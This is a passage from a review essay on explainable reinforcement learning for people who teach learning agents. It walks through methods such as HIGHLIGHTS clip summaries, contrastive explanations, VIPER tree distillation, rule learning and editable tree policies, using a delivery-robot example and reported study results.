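The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, 50 times in Amir and Amir's experiments, and keeps a summary of at most five clips. It computes the importance of every state the agent reaches and adds a clip of that state if the summary has room. Once the summary is full, a new clip replaces the one with the least important state, but only if the new clip's state is more important. Each clip covers 40 consecutive states and ends ten states after the important one, so the viewer can see how the agent got into the situation and what happened after its choice.

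After choosing a state, the algorithm skips the next 50 so that clips don't overlap. The summary therefore doesn't always contain the five most important states. For example, if the robot passes a moderately important door 20 states before the junction, the algorithm may choose the door and then skip the junction on that run.

Important states also tend to resemble each other, so all five clips may show nearly the same thing. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares a new state only with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state if the new one is more important. Suppose a summary has room for two clips and contains the junction (importance 4.0) and a lift door (2.5). The robot then reaches a second junction, much like the first, with an importance of 3.0. The basic method replaces the lift door with the second junction, so the summary shows two junctions. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares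 the second junction only with the first, which is more important, so it keeps the lift door.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that had trained on a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose the one they would want to play for them. They earned a 10-cent bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with five random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first five clips of the agent's play.

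The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on. A teacher who watches a rollout from the start and runs out of time could make the same mistake. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more diverse summaries helped further with the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

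People's confidence did not reliably reflect how well they chose between agents. In the first experiment, people chose significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips on only one pair of agents, and they were no more confident on that pair. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

### When the agent's estimates are wrong

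The three Pac-Man agents resemble checkpoints of a single learner, so these experiments are fairly close to a teacher's situation. But people only had to pick the better agent, not identify what either still had to learn. They rated HIGHLIGHTS as significantly more helpful than the other summaries only for the agent with the most training. Amir and Amir offer two explanations. A weak agent has few skills to show, so any set of clips looks much the same. Its Q-values are also less accurate, so the method may misjudge which states are important.

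Suppose the delivery robot has just started to learn. It has never tried the stairs, and its Q-values at the junction are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, so the junction's importance is 0.1 instead of 4.0. In a storeroom, it once turned left and bumped into a trolley that happened to be there. Its Q-values there are now −2.0 for turning left and 0.5 for driving straight on, so the storeroom's importance is 2.5. The summary would show the robot crossing an empty storeroom and leave out the junction, where the teacher could help most. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance values of several agents, but a teacher with one new learner may have no other agents to use.

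Importance can mislead even when the Q-values are accurate. The junction's importance of 4.0 comes entirely from the stairs, which the robot hardly ever takes. The teacher cares about the choice between the two corridors, where the gap is 0.4. If the building's owner closed the stairs, the junction's importance would fall to 0.4 and its clip would probably disappear from the summary, even though the choice between the corridors would be unchanged.

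Some methods instead compare the best action with the second best, which would give 0.4 from the start. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) points out that such gaps also depend on how easily an agent can return to its usual course after one unusual action. If the robot can turn round after two metres in the wrong corridor, the gap is small, even if the teacher cares a lot about which corridor it usually uses.

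*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also criticises choosing the states with the largest gaps, arguing that they tend to show an agent at its best, while people also need to see its limitations. That would be a serious fault in a display for teachers, who are looking for things to correct. Such displays don't always leave out the limitations, though. In Amir and Amir's second experiment, people often mentioned that the more diverse summary had shown the weakest agent being caught by a ghost.

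A teacher can avoid relying on the agent's estimates by requesting particular clips. In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), people use menus to specify how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the system searches recorded behaviour for matches. The robot's teacher could ask for clips that start at the junction and end in the long corridor, and finding none would suggest that the robot rarely goes that way. People with some knowledge of AI found faults in trained agents more successfully with this system than with a fixed summary. However, they did not correct the faults, and in interactive training the system would have to record new behaviour after every policy update.

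HIGHLIGHTS also summarises each agent separately, so it is poorly suited to comparing an old policy with a new one. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead selects moments when two policies choose different actions.

### Why this corridor and not the other?

A teacher who disagrees with an agent's choice may want to know why it did not do something else. A contrastive explanation compares what the agent does (the fact) with the alternative the person has in mind (the foil). Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues generate such explanations by simulating what would happen in each case (*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, 2018).

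Their method first turns the teacher's question into a second policy, by adding a bonus to the Q-value of the action the teacher asked about:

Q-value in the foil policy = learned Q-value + bonus

If the teacher asks why the robot doesn't take the long corridor, the bonus has to be larger than 0.4. A bonus of 0.5 raises the long corridor's value from 4.6 to 5.1, just above the short corridor's 5.0. The bonus is proportional to e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the state the teacher asked about and σ sets how far the bonus reaches. At a distance of σ, 37 percent of the bonus is left, and at 3σ almost nothing. The simulated robot therefore takes the long corridor and then gradually returns to its usual behaviour, so the teacher sees what this robot would probably do there.

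The method then simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, using a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. If no such model exists, the system can learn one while the agent trains. Classifiers translate the predicted states into concepts that people understand, and the explanation reports only the consequences that differ. At the junction, the simulations might predict this:

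| Expected consequence | Short corridor (fact) | Long corridor (foil) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the parcel | Yes | Yes |
| Passes a ward where patients are sleeping | Yes | No |
| Has to recharge on the way back | No | Yes |

The explanation would leave out the delivery and mention only the ward and the recharging. This is useful if the teacher prefers the long corridor because of the patients. The robot's model correctly predicts that the short corridor will take it past the ward, so the teacher could use reward shaping to penalise passing the ward. If the simulation instead predicted a locked door in the long corridor that somebody had unlocked last week, the robot would need new experience of the corridor rather than a different reward.

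The ward can appear in the explanation only if the designers trained a classifier to recognise it. The predictions also have to be right, and they are likely to be least reliable for actions the robot has rarely tried. Early in training, the teacher may ask about those actions.

van der Waa and colleagues did not test whether such explanations help people teach. They showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for an agent that had to cross a small grid while avoiding traps and a monster, and asked which one helped them more to understand the agent. People preferred explanations with plenty of information, and explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of a single action. As van der Waa and colleagues note, the best next move in this grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. A teacher who is puzzled by one turn at a junction might prefer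 the shorter answer.

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) presents a method for explaining why a team of agents did not take a particular action in a given state. The method compares that state with states in which the agents do take the action, and reports how they differ. If a teacher asked why a single delivery robot didn't take the long corridor, the answer might be that it does so only when something blocks the short one. The teacher would learn that the robot already uses the long corridor in some situations, but not what it expects to gain or lose by taking it.

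### Rollouts between rounds of teaching

In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) tested whether showing people selected behaviour improves their teaching. In the study, 26 students and staff at Monash University taught a simulated robot to reach two goals on a grid from any starting point. Participants gave demonstrations in sets of five. After each set, the robot inferred a reward function from all the demonstrations so far and computed the best policy for it. One group then watched five rollouts of this policy before giving the next set, while the other group saw no rollouts until the end of the study. Both groups saw the percentage of starting points from which the robot reached a goal that the participant had demonstrated.

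The system selected rollouts by outcome, not by Q-values. It ran the policy from many starting points, sorted the runs into successes and failures, and showed participants five in roughly the same proportion as in the full set of runs, rounding the number of failures up. If the robot succeeded from 90 percent of starting points, participants saw four successes and one failure. If the five rollouts had been chosen at random, participants would have had a 59 percent chance of seeing no failures.

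Every participant who saw rollouts taught the robot to reach the goal from all starting points, and this group needed significantly fewer demonstrations. Six participants in the group without rollouts used up all ten sets of demonstrations, and four of them never got the robot to 100 percent. One participant in that group gave up after seeing no change in the performance figure. A participant who saw rollouts realised that the robot was "not going to learn from one side" and so knew where to demonstrate next.

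Gu and colleagues also tested participants' understanding after the first and last sets of demonstrations. Participants predicted the robot's next action in five random states. For five more states, they predicted whether the robot would reach the preferred goal, the other goal or neither.

| Correct predictions out of five | Without rollouts | With rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, after the first set | 1.5 | 2.3 |
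| Next action, after the last set | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Goal, after the first set | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Goal, after the last set | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The group with rollouts did significantly better on all four measures, though the researchers lost six people's goal predictions to a processing error. Guessing among the three possible outcomes would give 1.7 correct goal predictions on average, so people without rollouts initially knew almost nothing about where their robot would end up. But the group with rollouts had just watched the same policy five times, so their better predictions are not surprising.

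The two groups gave similar ratings for how well they understood the robot, how well they taught it, how satisfied they were with it and how demanding the task was. Gu and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that better understanding led to better teaching, but the experiment shows only that both improved. For example, a teacher who sees the robot get stuck in the left-hand corner can add a demonstration there without being able to predict anything else about its policy.

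This is the most direct evidence so far that selected rollouts improve the teaching outcome, but it comes from a small, easy task. The robot learned from demonstrations and then computed a complete policy at once, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error may behave erratically for a long time. Most participants also rated themselves as fairly experienced in robotics and machine learning. The performance figure did not measure whether the robot had chosen the right goal. The comparison group saw no rollouts during teaching, so it remains unknown whether this way of selecting them is better than picking five at random.

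Earlier work by Sena and Howard, summarised by Gu and colleagues, suggests that it matters which rollouts teachers see. Rollouts improved teaching when they showed how far the robot's learning extended to new starting points, but not when they began at points that people had already taught or had chosen themselves. Teachers may not know where the gaps in their teaching are, so there is reason to be cautious about systems that leave the whole choice to them.

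The kind of mistake probably matters too. A robot that gets stuck on one side of the grid needs a demonstration from that side, but the coffee-mug robot's mistake could have had several causes.

### Comparing whole groups of behaviours

Teachers who give preferences have even more to choose from, since 200 clips form 19,900 possible pairs. A conventional tool selects which pairs the teacher sees. The tool in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* displays all the clips from a round of training on one circular chart, sorted by similarity into groups and subgroups. The teacher picks two groups, watches their clips side by side, moves any clip that doesn't fit, and marks the better group. Grey lines suggest comparisons for which three versions of the learned reward model give conflicting predictions, and coloured lines show the choices the teacher has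 already made. The chart leaves out the predicted rewards so that they don't influence the teacher's preferences.

One choice between groups produces several preferences for the learner. If the teacher prefers a group of eight clips to a group of five, the system draws eight pairs, enough to include every clip at least once. The researchers also tried using all 40 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often stopped improving at a mediocre level.

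Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right, once with each tool and in varying order. They gave feedback in seven rounds of three minutes, and the system retrained the policy after each round. With the group tool, they gave 87 percent more preferences, and a slightly smaller share of these contradicted the true reward (10.8 percent against 12.8 percent). The policies trained with the group tool were better in seven of the ten sessions and on average (1043 against 648).

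The researchers do not claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant, because ten participants are too few. One policy, with a reward of more than 2,500, accounts for about a quarter of the group tool's total reward. Participants found the conventional tool easier to use, and some said the group tool was more mentally demanding.

Even if the advantage is real, the experiment cannot show whether it came from the chart or from the larger number of preferences. Simulations in the same paper partly separate these explanations. When simulated teachers could give the same number of preferences with every method, group comparisons selected by the system did worse than pairs. Group comparisons selected by the simulated teacher did best, although their lead over pairs was not significant (p = 0.08). This suggests that a good choice of what to compare matters more than comparing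 in groups. But the simulated teacher chose by looking up the true reward of each clip, which a person can only estimate by watching. In the experiment, the researchers told participants to follow the system's suggestions two-thirds of the time, so people made only about a third of the choices themselves.

The chart also gets crowded. The researchers recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that the design would work for very large collections of behaviour, such as those of language models.

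### Predicting a policy and teaching it

Many studies of selected behaviour test only whether people understand a policy that no longer changes. For example, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked people to rank the priorities of a trained agent. In Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, the robot is the teacher and people have to learn its policy.

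One of the robots in this study delivers packages and loses 1 point for every step and 3 for crossing mud. People know that steps and mud affect the reward, but not by how much. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, they can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If it crosses mud when a detour would take four extra steps, they can infer that the penalty for mud is no larger than the penalty for four steps. The system keeps an estimate of what each person believes about these penalties and picks demonstrations that differ from what someone with those beliefs would expect. It also tests people after each lesson, corrects their mistakes, and gives them another demonstration and more tests on whatever they got wrong.

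Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analysed three groups of 68. The first group saw a fixed series of demonstrations, the second also took tests and received corrections, and the third had the full system. Everyone then predicted the robot's path in new surroundings. The researchers scored each prediction by how much less reward it would earn than the best path. The average loss was 0.42 with the fixed series and 0.24 with the full system, a reduction of 43 percent (p = 0.027). The second group averaged 0.29, not significantly different from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the harder of two tasks. The groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood the robot.

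This is good evidence that people learn to predict a policy better when the system adapts its demonstrations to what they believe. HIGHLIGHTS, by contrast, selects the same clips for everyone. But nobody in the study tried to change the policy, and a person who can predict what a robot will do may still not know how to guide it. Suppose one delivery robot has Q-values of 5.0 for the short corridor and 4.6 for the long one, and another has 5.0 and 1.5. When neither is exploring, both always take the short corridor, so a teacher who has learned this can predict both correctly. A lasting bonus of 0.5 for the long corridor would change the first robot's choice but not the second's.

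A test of prediction also doesn't measure whether people noticed anything wrong. Lee and colleagues' participants had to learn what the robot valued, while a teacher has to spot where the robot's behaviour differs from what the teacher wants. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) continues this line of research, again with people as the learners.

It is also unclear whether the method would work on an agent in training. It assumes that the robot always takes the best path for its reward, so that every detour reveals something about its priorities. A half-trained robot may take a detour because it hasn't yet found the direct route, and a teacher who made the same assumption would wrongly conclude that it was avoiding something. Participants also went through a median of 11 demonstrations and tests for the easier task and 22 for the harder one. In interactive training,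 the next policy update could make some of what they had learned out of date.

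## Showing the structure of a policy while it is being learned

Even when a system chooses its clips well, a teacher sees only a small part of what the agent does. Some researchers instead try to show how the whole policy works, by translating it into readable rules or by drawing the neural network itself. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a review of 189 studies, lists questions that people bring to such methods, including "how does the agent work?" and "how can I get the agent to do _?" A readable policy may show a teacher how the agent works, but the teacher also needs to know how to get it to do what they want.

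### From a network to a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. For the delivery robot, the first question might be whether it is at a junction and, if so, the next might be whether something blocks the short corridor. Each question or action is a node.

Distillation means training a simpler, readable model, such as a tree, to imitate a policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present a method for this called VIPER. It works as follows:

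1. Run the trained network in the environment and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action that the network chooses there.
3. Weight each state by what the worst mistake there would cost, which is the value of the state minus its lowest Q-value. Then draw a new set of examples from the recordings, picking states with larger weights more often.
4. Fit a tree to these examples. The program tries many questions about single features, such as "Is the battery below 30 percent?", and keeps the one that best separates states with different actions. It then does the same within each of the two resulting groups, and so on.
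5. Run the tree in the environment, label the states it reaches with the network's actions, add them to the recordings and go back to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in a test. Step 5 comes from DAgger. If the network always takes the action it rates highest, the weight in step 3 equals the quantity HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick clips. For networks that output only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as Q-values.

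Two measures of the tree's quality are its fidelity, which is how often it chooses the same action as the network, and the reward it earns when it controls the agent.

Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on the video game Pong, with a few numbers describing the ball and the paddle as input instead of the screen image. A tree with 769 nodes matched the network's score of 21, the highest possible. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A tree with a single question was enough to control a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright while moving to the right.

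Few teachers would read a 769-node tree between two pieces of guidance, and smaller trees play worse. In Pong, VIPER's tree scored 20 with 127 nodes, but with 31 nodes it scored 0, which only matched its opponent. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can trace a single decision through a deep VIPER tree but cannot work through the computation in their heads. VIPER's trees are also larger than they need to be for the reward they earn, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that some policies don't suit trees at all, so the trees distilled from them perform poorly.

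Bastani and colleagues cared less about size and wanted trees that a program could check for safety. They did not give the trees to teachers. They used one to find a flaw in a simplified version of Pong and repaired it by hand, but the repair changed the finished tree, not the network's training.

### Two trees with the same fidelity

Suppose the researchers record 100 decisions by the delivery robot, 10 at the junction and 90 in corridors. As before, the best and worst Q-values are 4.0 apart at the junction, where the stairs are worst, and 0.1 apart in the corridors, where pausing is worst. The robot always takes the action with the highest value. Two trees each imitate it correctly in 90 of the 100 states:

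| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Pauses in 10 corridor states | Takes the stairs in all 10 junction states |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |
| Expected loss from each mistake | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Sum of these losses | 1 | 40 |
| Fidelity after weighting | 98% | 18% |

The last row uses VIPER's weights, which are 4.0 for each junction state and 0.1 for each corridor state. The junction makes up 10 percent of the recordings but 82 percent of the total weight (40/49). A program that fits a tree to the weighted examples will therefore avoid Tree B's mistake first.

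Bastani and colleagues prove that ranking two policies by plain fidelity can put the worse one first. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The largest reward lies behind a turning near the left end, and one almost as large lies at the right end. The network goes left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left matches the network at every step except the turning, but gets no reward because it misses that turning. A policy that always goes right gets nearly the full reward, even though it matches the network almost nowhere.

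However, the weights can hide behaviour that a teacher needs to correct. Suppose the robot has learned to pause in front of ten doors, blocking people from getting out. Its Q-values for pausing and driving on differ by only 0.1, because the reward does not include the inconvenience. A small tree may well leave out this habit, since getting it wrong reduces the robot's expected return so little. The teacher would then see a tree with high weighted fidelity and no sign of the pausing. A list of states in which the tree and the network disagree would help.

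VIPER's last step causes a similar problem during training. It keeps the tree that performs best, which may be one that outperforms a half-trained network by leaving out some of its mistakes. That helps if the tree will control the robot, but a teacher who wants to know what the network still gets wrong won't see those mistakes in the tree.

### Soft trees and short lists of rules

An ordinary tree sends each state down exactly one path. In a soft decision tree, which Frosst and Hinton (2017) proposed in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, every question has a probabilistic answer. Each branching node multiplies the features x by learned weights w, adds a number b, and turns the result into a probability:

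probability of taking the first branch = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Each path ends in a set of action probabilities. Suppose a tree for the junction has one branching node, with a weight of 2 for the battery level, −3 for an obstacle in the short corridor, and b = 0. The first branch gives the short corridor a probability of 90 percent, and the second gives it 20 percent. With the battery at 0.6 and no obstacle, the weighted sum is 1.2, so the probability of the first branch is 77 percent. The agent takes the short corridor with a probability of 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.2, or 74 percent. An obstacle lowers this to 30 percent.

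Soft trees can imitate simple policies well. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distilled a pole-balancing network with 38,531 parameters into both soft and ordinary trees, and both kinds performed as well as the network. In the soft tree shown in the paper, the first node depended mostly on the pole's angle. Replacing a trained soft tree's probabilities with yes-or-no answers makes it easier to read but can make it perform much worse, according to *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

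*Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees* (Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a network that plays a research version of Super Mario. The weights of each branching node form a filter over the scene. These filters show which regions of the state are important, according to *When RL and Control meet*, a talk by one of the researchers (Nowé, 2025). The researchers describe their work as preliminary steps towards interpreting the learned behaviour. A filter might show a teacher that the space in front of Mario matters, but not whether a coin there makes him run or jump.

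The same Brussels group later turned to rules that name the contents of a state. A policy often has no clear preference between several actions, so *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) counts an action as acceptable in a state if its probability is at least 90 percent of the best action's. The program that searches for rules can use any acceptable action, which lets it cover many states with one rule.

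In one example, an agent has to reach the top right corner of a 20 × 20 grid without stepping in some mud near the centre. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. A standard rule learner is given one of the two actions at random in each cell, so it divides the grid into many small regions. The new method starts with two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules ignore the mud, so the method runs the original policy, finds the states where the policy's action differs from the rules, and adds exceptions. The final set has seven rules, and the agent avoids the mud. The first two rules remain as a summary, with the exceptions listed underneath.

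For Super Mario, the first stage produced ten rules from 50 recorded games, such as "if there is a brick here and a red coin there, go right". In seven of them the action was to jump, which was usually the best action but not enough to finish the level. After the second stage, the rules scored about as well as the network but were harder to read. For example, one of the original rules had two conditions, while an exception to it had seven.

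Coppens and colleagues worked with a policy that had finished learning, and did not test the rules on users. A summary of the finished policy cannot show how learning progressed, which was one of VUB AI Lab's aims. Suppose the method were applied to the robot when it had just started to learn, with Q-values at the junction of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the robot takes the short corridor with a probability of 35.6 percent and each of the other two actions with 32.2 percent. Since 32.2 is just over 90 percent of 35.6, all three actions count as acceptable, and the summary might contain a rule that sends the robot up the stairs. The teacher could easily mistake the robot's lack of a preference for a bad habit.

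### When the tree changes but the behaviour doesn't

A teacher who wants to follow the robot's progress might ask for a new tree at every checkpoint. The trees can differ greatly even if the policy has hardly changed, because the fitting program chooses one question at a time and each choice depends on the questions above it.

Suppose the robot drives slowly in some places and fast in others. Across 100 recorded states, the question "Is the corridor narrow?" predicts its speed correctly in 91 and "Is there a door nearby?" in 90, so the program puts the corridor question at the top of the tree. The next policy update changes the robot's speed in just two of these states, both places where only the corridor question used to be correct. The corridor question is now correct in 89 states and the door question in 92, so the door question moves to the top. The program then divides the states differently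 and may choose new questions at every level below. The teacher sees a tree about doors instead of corridors and may think that yesterday's lesson about doors has worked, although the robot behaves as before in 98 of the 100 states.

The tree can change even if the policy doesn't. VIPER fits each tree to a random sample of examples, so two runs on the same checkpoint may give different trees. VIPER's weights also depend on Q-values, which continue to change when the robot's choices stay the same. If the robot's Q-value for the stairs rises from 1.0 to 4.0, the weight of each junction state falls from 4.0 to 1.0. In the example with 100 decisions, the junction's share of the total weight drops from 82 to 53 percent. The robot still takes the short corridor every time, but mistakes at the junction now count less when a small tree is fitted.

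Conversely, the agent may make progress without the tree changing. If the long corridor's Q-value rises from 4.6 to 4.9, the teacher's guidance is working, but a tree that contains only the chosen actions will look the same until the long corridor's Q-value exceeds the short one's.

One way to avoid these jumps is to grow a single tree as the agent learns. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* traces this approach to UTree, a method from the 1990s. The teacher would see new branches appear on a tree they already know. But *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that some of these methods can never revise a question once they have added it, which makes it hard to recover from early mistakes. Such mistakes are likely because the agent knows least early in training.

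The two-stage rules that Coppens and colleagues developed in Brussels suggest a compromise. A system could keep the previous checkpoint's rules and add exceptions only where the new policy differs from them. The summary would then change roughly as much as the behaviour did. If the agent changed its general approach, though, the rules would eventually need so many exceptions that it would be better to write new ones. The Brussels group refined the rules for one policy and did not try this across checkpoints.

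A system can also measure how much of the change is noise. It could fit several trees to the same checkpoint. If they differ from each other as much as they differ from the tree from an earlier checkpoint, the teacher should not draw conclusions from the change. This takes time because each tree needs many rollouts. The Pong tree took 80 rounds with ten rollouts each. It would be faster to report the number of recorded states in which the old and new policies choose different actions, two out of 100 in the speed example, and show the new tree only when that number is large.

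*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shows series of similar trees so that people can see which branches disappear and how performance changes. However, these trees are steps in simplifying one distilled policy, not stages of learning. A branch disappears because the program cut it, not because the agent forgot something.

### Drawing the updates to the network

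*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) draws the neural network itself, without first representing it as a tree. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and a number called a weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. REVEAL-IT shows units as circles and weights as lines between them, with thicker lines for weights that changed more in the last update. On the right of the display, red circles mark the units that were active when the agent took a test.

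The agent's policy network had four layers of 64 units, far too many connections to inspect by eye. Ao and colleagues therefore train graph neural networks, which are networks that take a diagram of circles and lines as input, to pick out the important changes. The agent practises short tasks, such as finding an apple or opening a microwave, which are steps in longer household jobs. After practice on a task, the system measures how much the agent has improved at it:

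learning progress = expected reward with the new policy − expected reward with the old policy

One graph network, the predictor, learns to estimate this progress from the diagram of weight changes. Another, the explainer, searches for the smallest part of the diagram that still leads to the same prediction, and the display highlights that part. The system then chooses the next practice tasks by their predicted progress in most rounds and at random in the rest.

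The researchers report that changes to the network increasingly overlapped with the units active in tests as training went on. They also found that related tasks, such as opening the microwave and taking an apple out of it, changed some of the same parts of the network. The mix of tasks shifted in a plausible order, with practice in looking for objects and picking them up becoming more frequent and then declining, presumably because the agent had little more to learn from it.

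On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household jobs, the agent trained with REVEAL-IT succeeded in 80 percent of attempts, compared with 4 percent for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 22 percent for the best vision-language model tested. When Ao and colleagues replaced their explainer with each of two existing ones, success fell to 64 and 52 percent. The results on six standard control tasks were less clear. Adding REVEAL-IT to three learning algorithms shortened training by 10 to 20 percent, but of the 18 scores, 11 rose and seven fell, and the paper's table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

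The household results are good evidence that the complete system trains a capable agent, but not that its display helps people. No teacher used the diagrams to decide what the agent should practise; the program made that choice. Several things could also explain the difference from PPO, including the division of long jobs into short tasks. Replacing only the explainer is a fairer test, and it shows that the explainer matters to the program.

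It is hard to see how a teacher could use the diagram. Its circles are unlabelled, unlike the nodes of a tree, which contain questions, and a thick line does not always mean that the behaviour has changed. For example, a signal that passes through weights of 2 and then 3 is multiplied by 6. If an update changes the weights to 4 and 1.5, the diagram shows two large changes, but the signal is still multiplied by 6. Conversely, a tiny change can reverse a decision between two actions with nearly equal Q-values. A red circle does not prove that a unit matters either, because the unit may be active during a successful test without contributing to the success.

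### Pictures of what the network distinguishes

A display can show how the network responds to different states instead of showing its weights. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given state. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) recorded the activations of 64 units while a simulated robot arm learned to pick up an object. They compressed the 64 numbers for each state into three and plotted each state as a point in three dimensions, coloured by its reward. States that produce similar activations lie close together in the plot.

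The researchers made these pictures from snapshots of the network at intervals during training. When an arm learned from camera images and the object was always in the same place, the points were scattered at first and became more orderly between 5,000 and 10,000 attempts. The arm's success rate also began to rise after about 5,000 attempts. When the object's position varied, all the points had collapsed into one by attempt 5,000. The network responded to every image in the same way, and the arm did not learn the task in a million steps.

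A teacher who saw this collapse would know that more feedback on individual actions was unlikely to help, because the network could no longer distinguish the situations. A low success rate alone would not show this. An orderly picture is less informative, because it can appear before the agent has learned anything. Some agents received images that another network had already compressed into a short code, and these agents' pictures were orderly before training began, when the policy network's weights were still random. A teacher might have mistaken this order for progress.

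Successive pictures can also mislead in the same way as successive trees. If a program compresses each snapshot separately, the cloud of points may rotate or flip even if the distances between the points have hardly changed. McInroe and colleagues used the pictures to study learning and do not report anyone changing the training because of them.

Luo, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, come closer to finding a fault and correcting it. Their simulated drone collects cubes by moving left, forward or right, and they trained three policies for it separately. One worked well, one had hardly trained, and one never moved left. They then compared three displays:

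- A map places similar camera images near each other and colours each by the drone's action. The good policy's colours formed clusters, those of the barely trained policy were scattered, and the faulty policy's map had no patches in the colour for "left".
- An artificial image shows what would make the network most likely to choose a certain action. For the good policy, the image for "left" had a cube blocking the view on the left. The barely trained policy's images were just noise.
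- A heatmap of each camera image showed that the faulty policy paid more attention to the horizon than to the cubes.

Glanois and others object that a network still in training may have nothing coherent to explain, and the barely trained policy is an example. The displays correctly show that it has learned nothing, but they don't help a teacher decide what to teach first.

The faulty policy had succeeded early on by moving right and forward, and large updates had then eliminated the action "left". Luo and colleagues fixed this by lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each attempt changes the network. They do not say whether the displays led them to this fix, and a simple count of the drone's actions would have revealed the missing one. None of the displays shows the cause, because each covers a finished policy and not the updates that produced it. A teacher who can only give guidance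 also could not apply this fix, having no access to the learning rate. Such a teacher might demonstrate some left turns instead, but the study did not test whether the displays would prompt anyone to do so or whether the drone would learn from it.

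## Policies whose structure the teacher can edit

Correcting a mistake in a distilled tree does not change the network that the tree imitates. Some researchers therefore use a readable tree or program as the policy itself, so the teacher's edits change the agent's behaviour at once.

### A tree trained by reinforcement learning

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) built such a policy for Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent share a kitchen and fetch ingredients, cook soup and serve it. Both players score the same points for every soup. The agent's policy is a decision tree that uses 13 yes-or-no features, which describe things such as what each player is holding. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf that gives probabilities for whole tasks, such as "get an onion",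 and a planning program works out the individual steps.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm improves a policy through many small adjustments. This is difficult with an ordinary decision tree, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no decision and so doesn't show which direction is better. Soft trees solve this problem with gradual answers, but their questions mix many features and are hard to read. Paleja and colleagues combine the two kinds of tree. Their tree chooses an errand through yes-or-no questions about one feature each, but the learning algorithm, PPO, treats the answers as gradual when it calculates how to adjust the tree.

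Larger trees were easier to train, so the researchers started with 256 leaves and pruned the tree afterwards. The pruning program removes branches that the agent can never reach. If an earlier check has shown that a pot is full, for instance, a later check on the same pot can have only one result. Pruning left two leaves for one kitchen and three for another. The pruned tree behaves exactly like the large one, whereas a tree of that size distilled from a network would probably behave differently from the network.

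After a round of the game, a person can open the tree in an editor and add or remove questions, change the feature used in a question, and change the errands in a leaf or their probabilities. Each path can have at most four questions, so the tree can have at most 16 leaves.

### Four rounds in the kitchen

Paleja and colleagues tested the editor with 50 people, whom they divided randomly into five groups of ten:

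| Group | Agent's policy | Person sees the tree | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | Yes | The person edits the tree |
| Automatic | Tree | Yes | The tree trains for five minutes with a model of the person |
| Visible tree | Tree | Yes | The tree stays the same |
| Hidden tree | Tree | No | The tree stays the same |
| Network | Neural network | No | The network stays the same |

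Everybody played four rounds in each of two kitchens and tried to get the highest score in the last round. In the first kitchen, a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass things to each other. In the second, they could work alone, but a soup with both onions and tomatoes earned more than a soup with one ingredient, and mixed soups were easier to make if the players shared ingredients.

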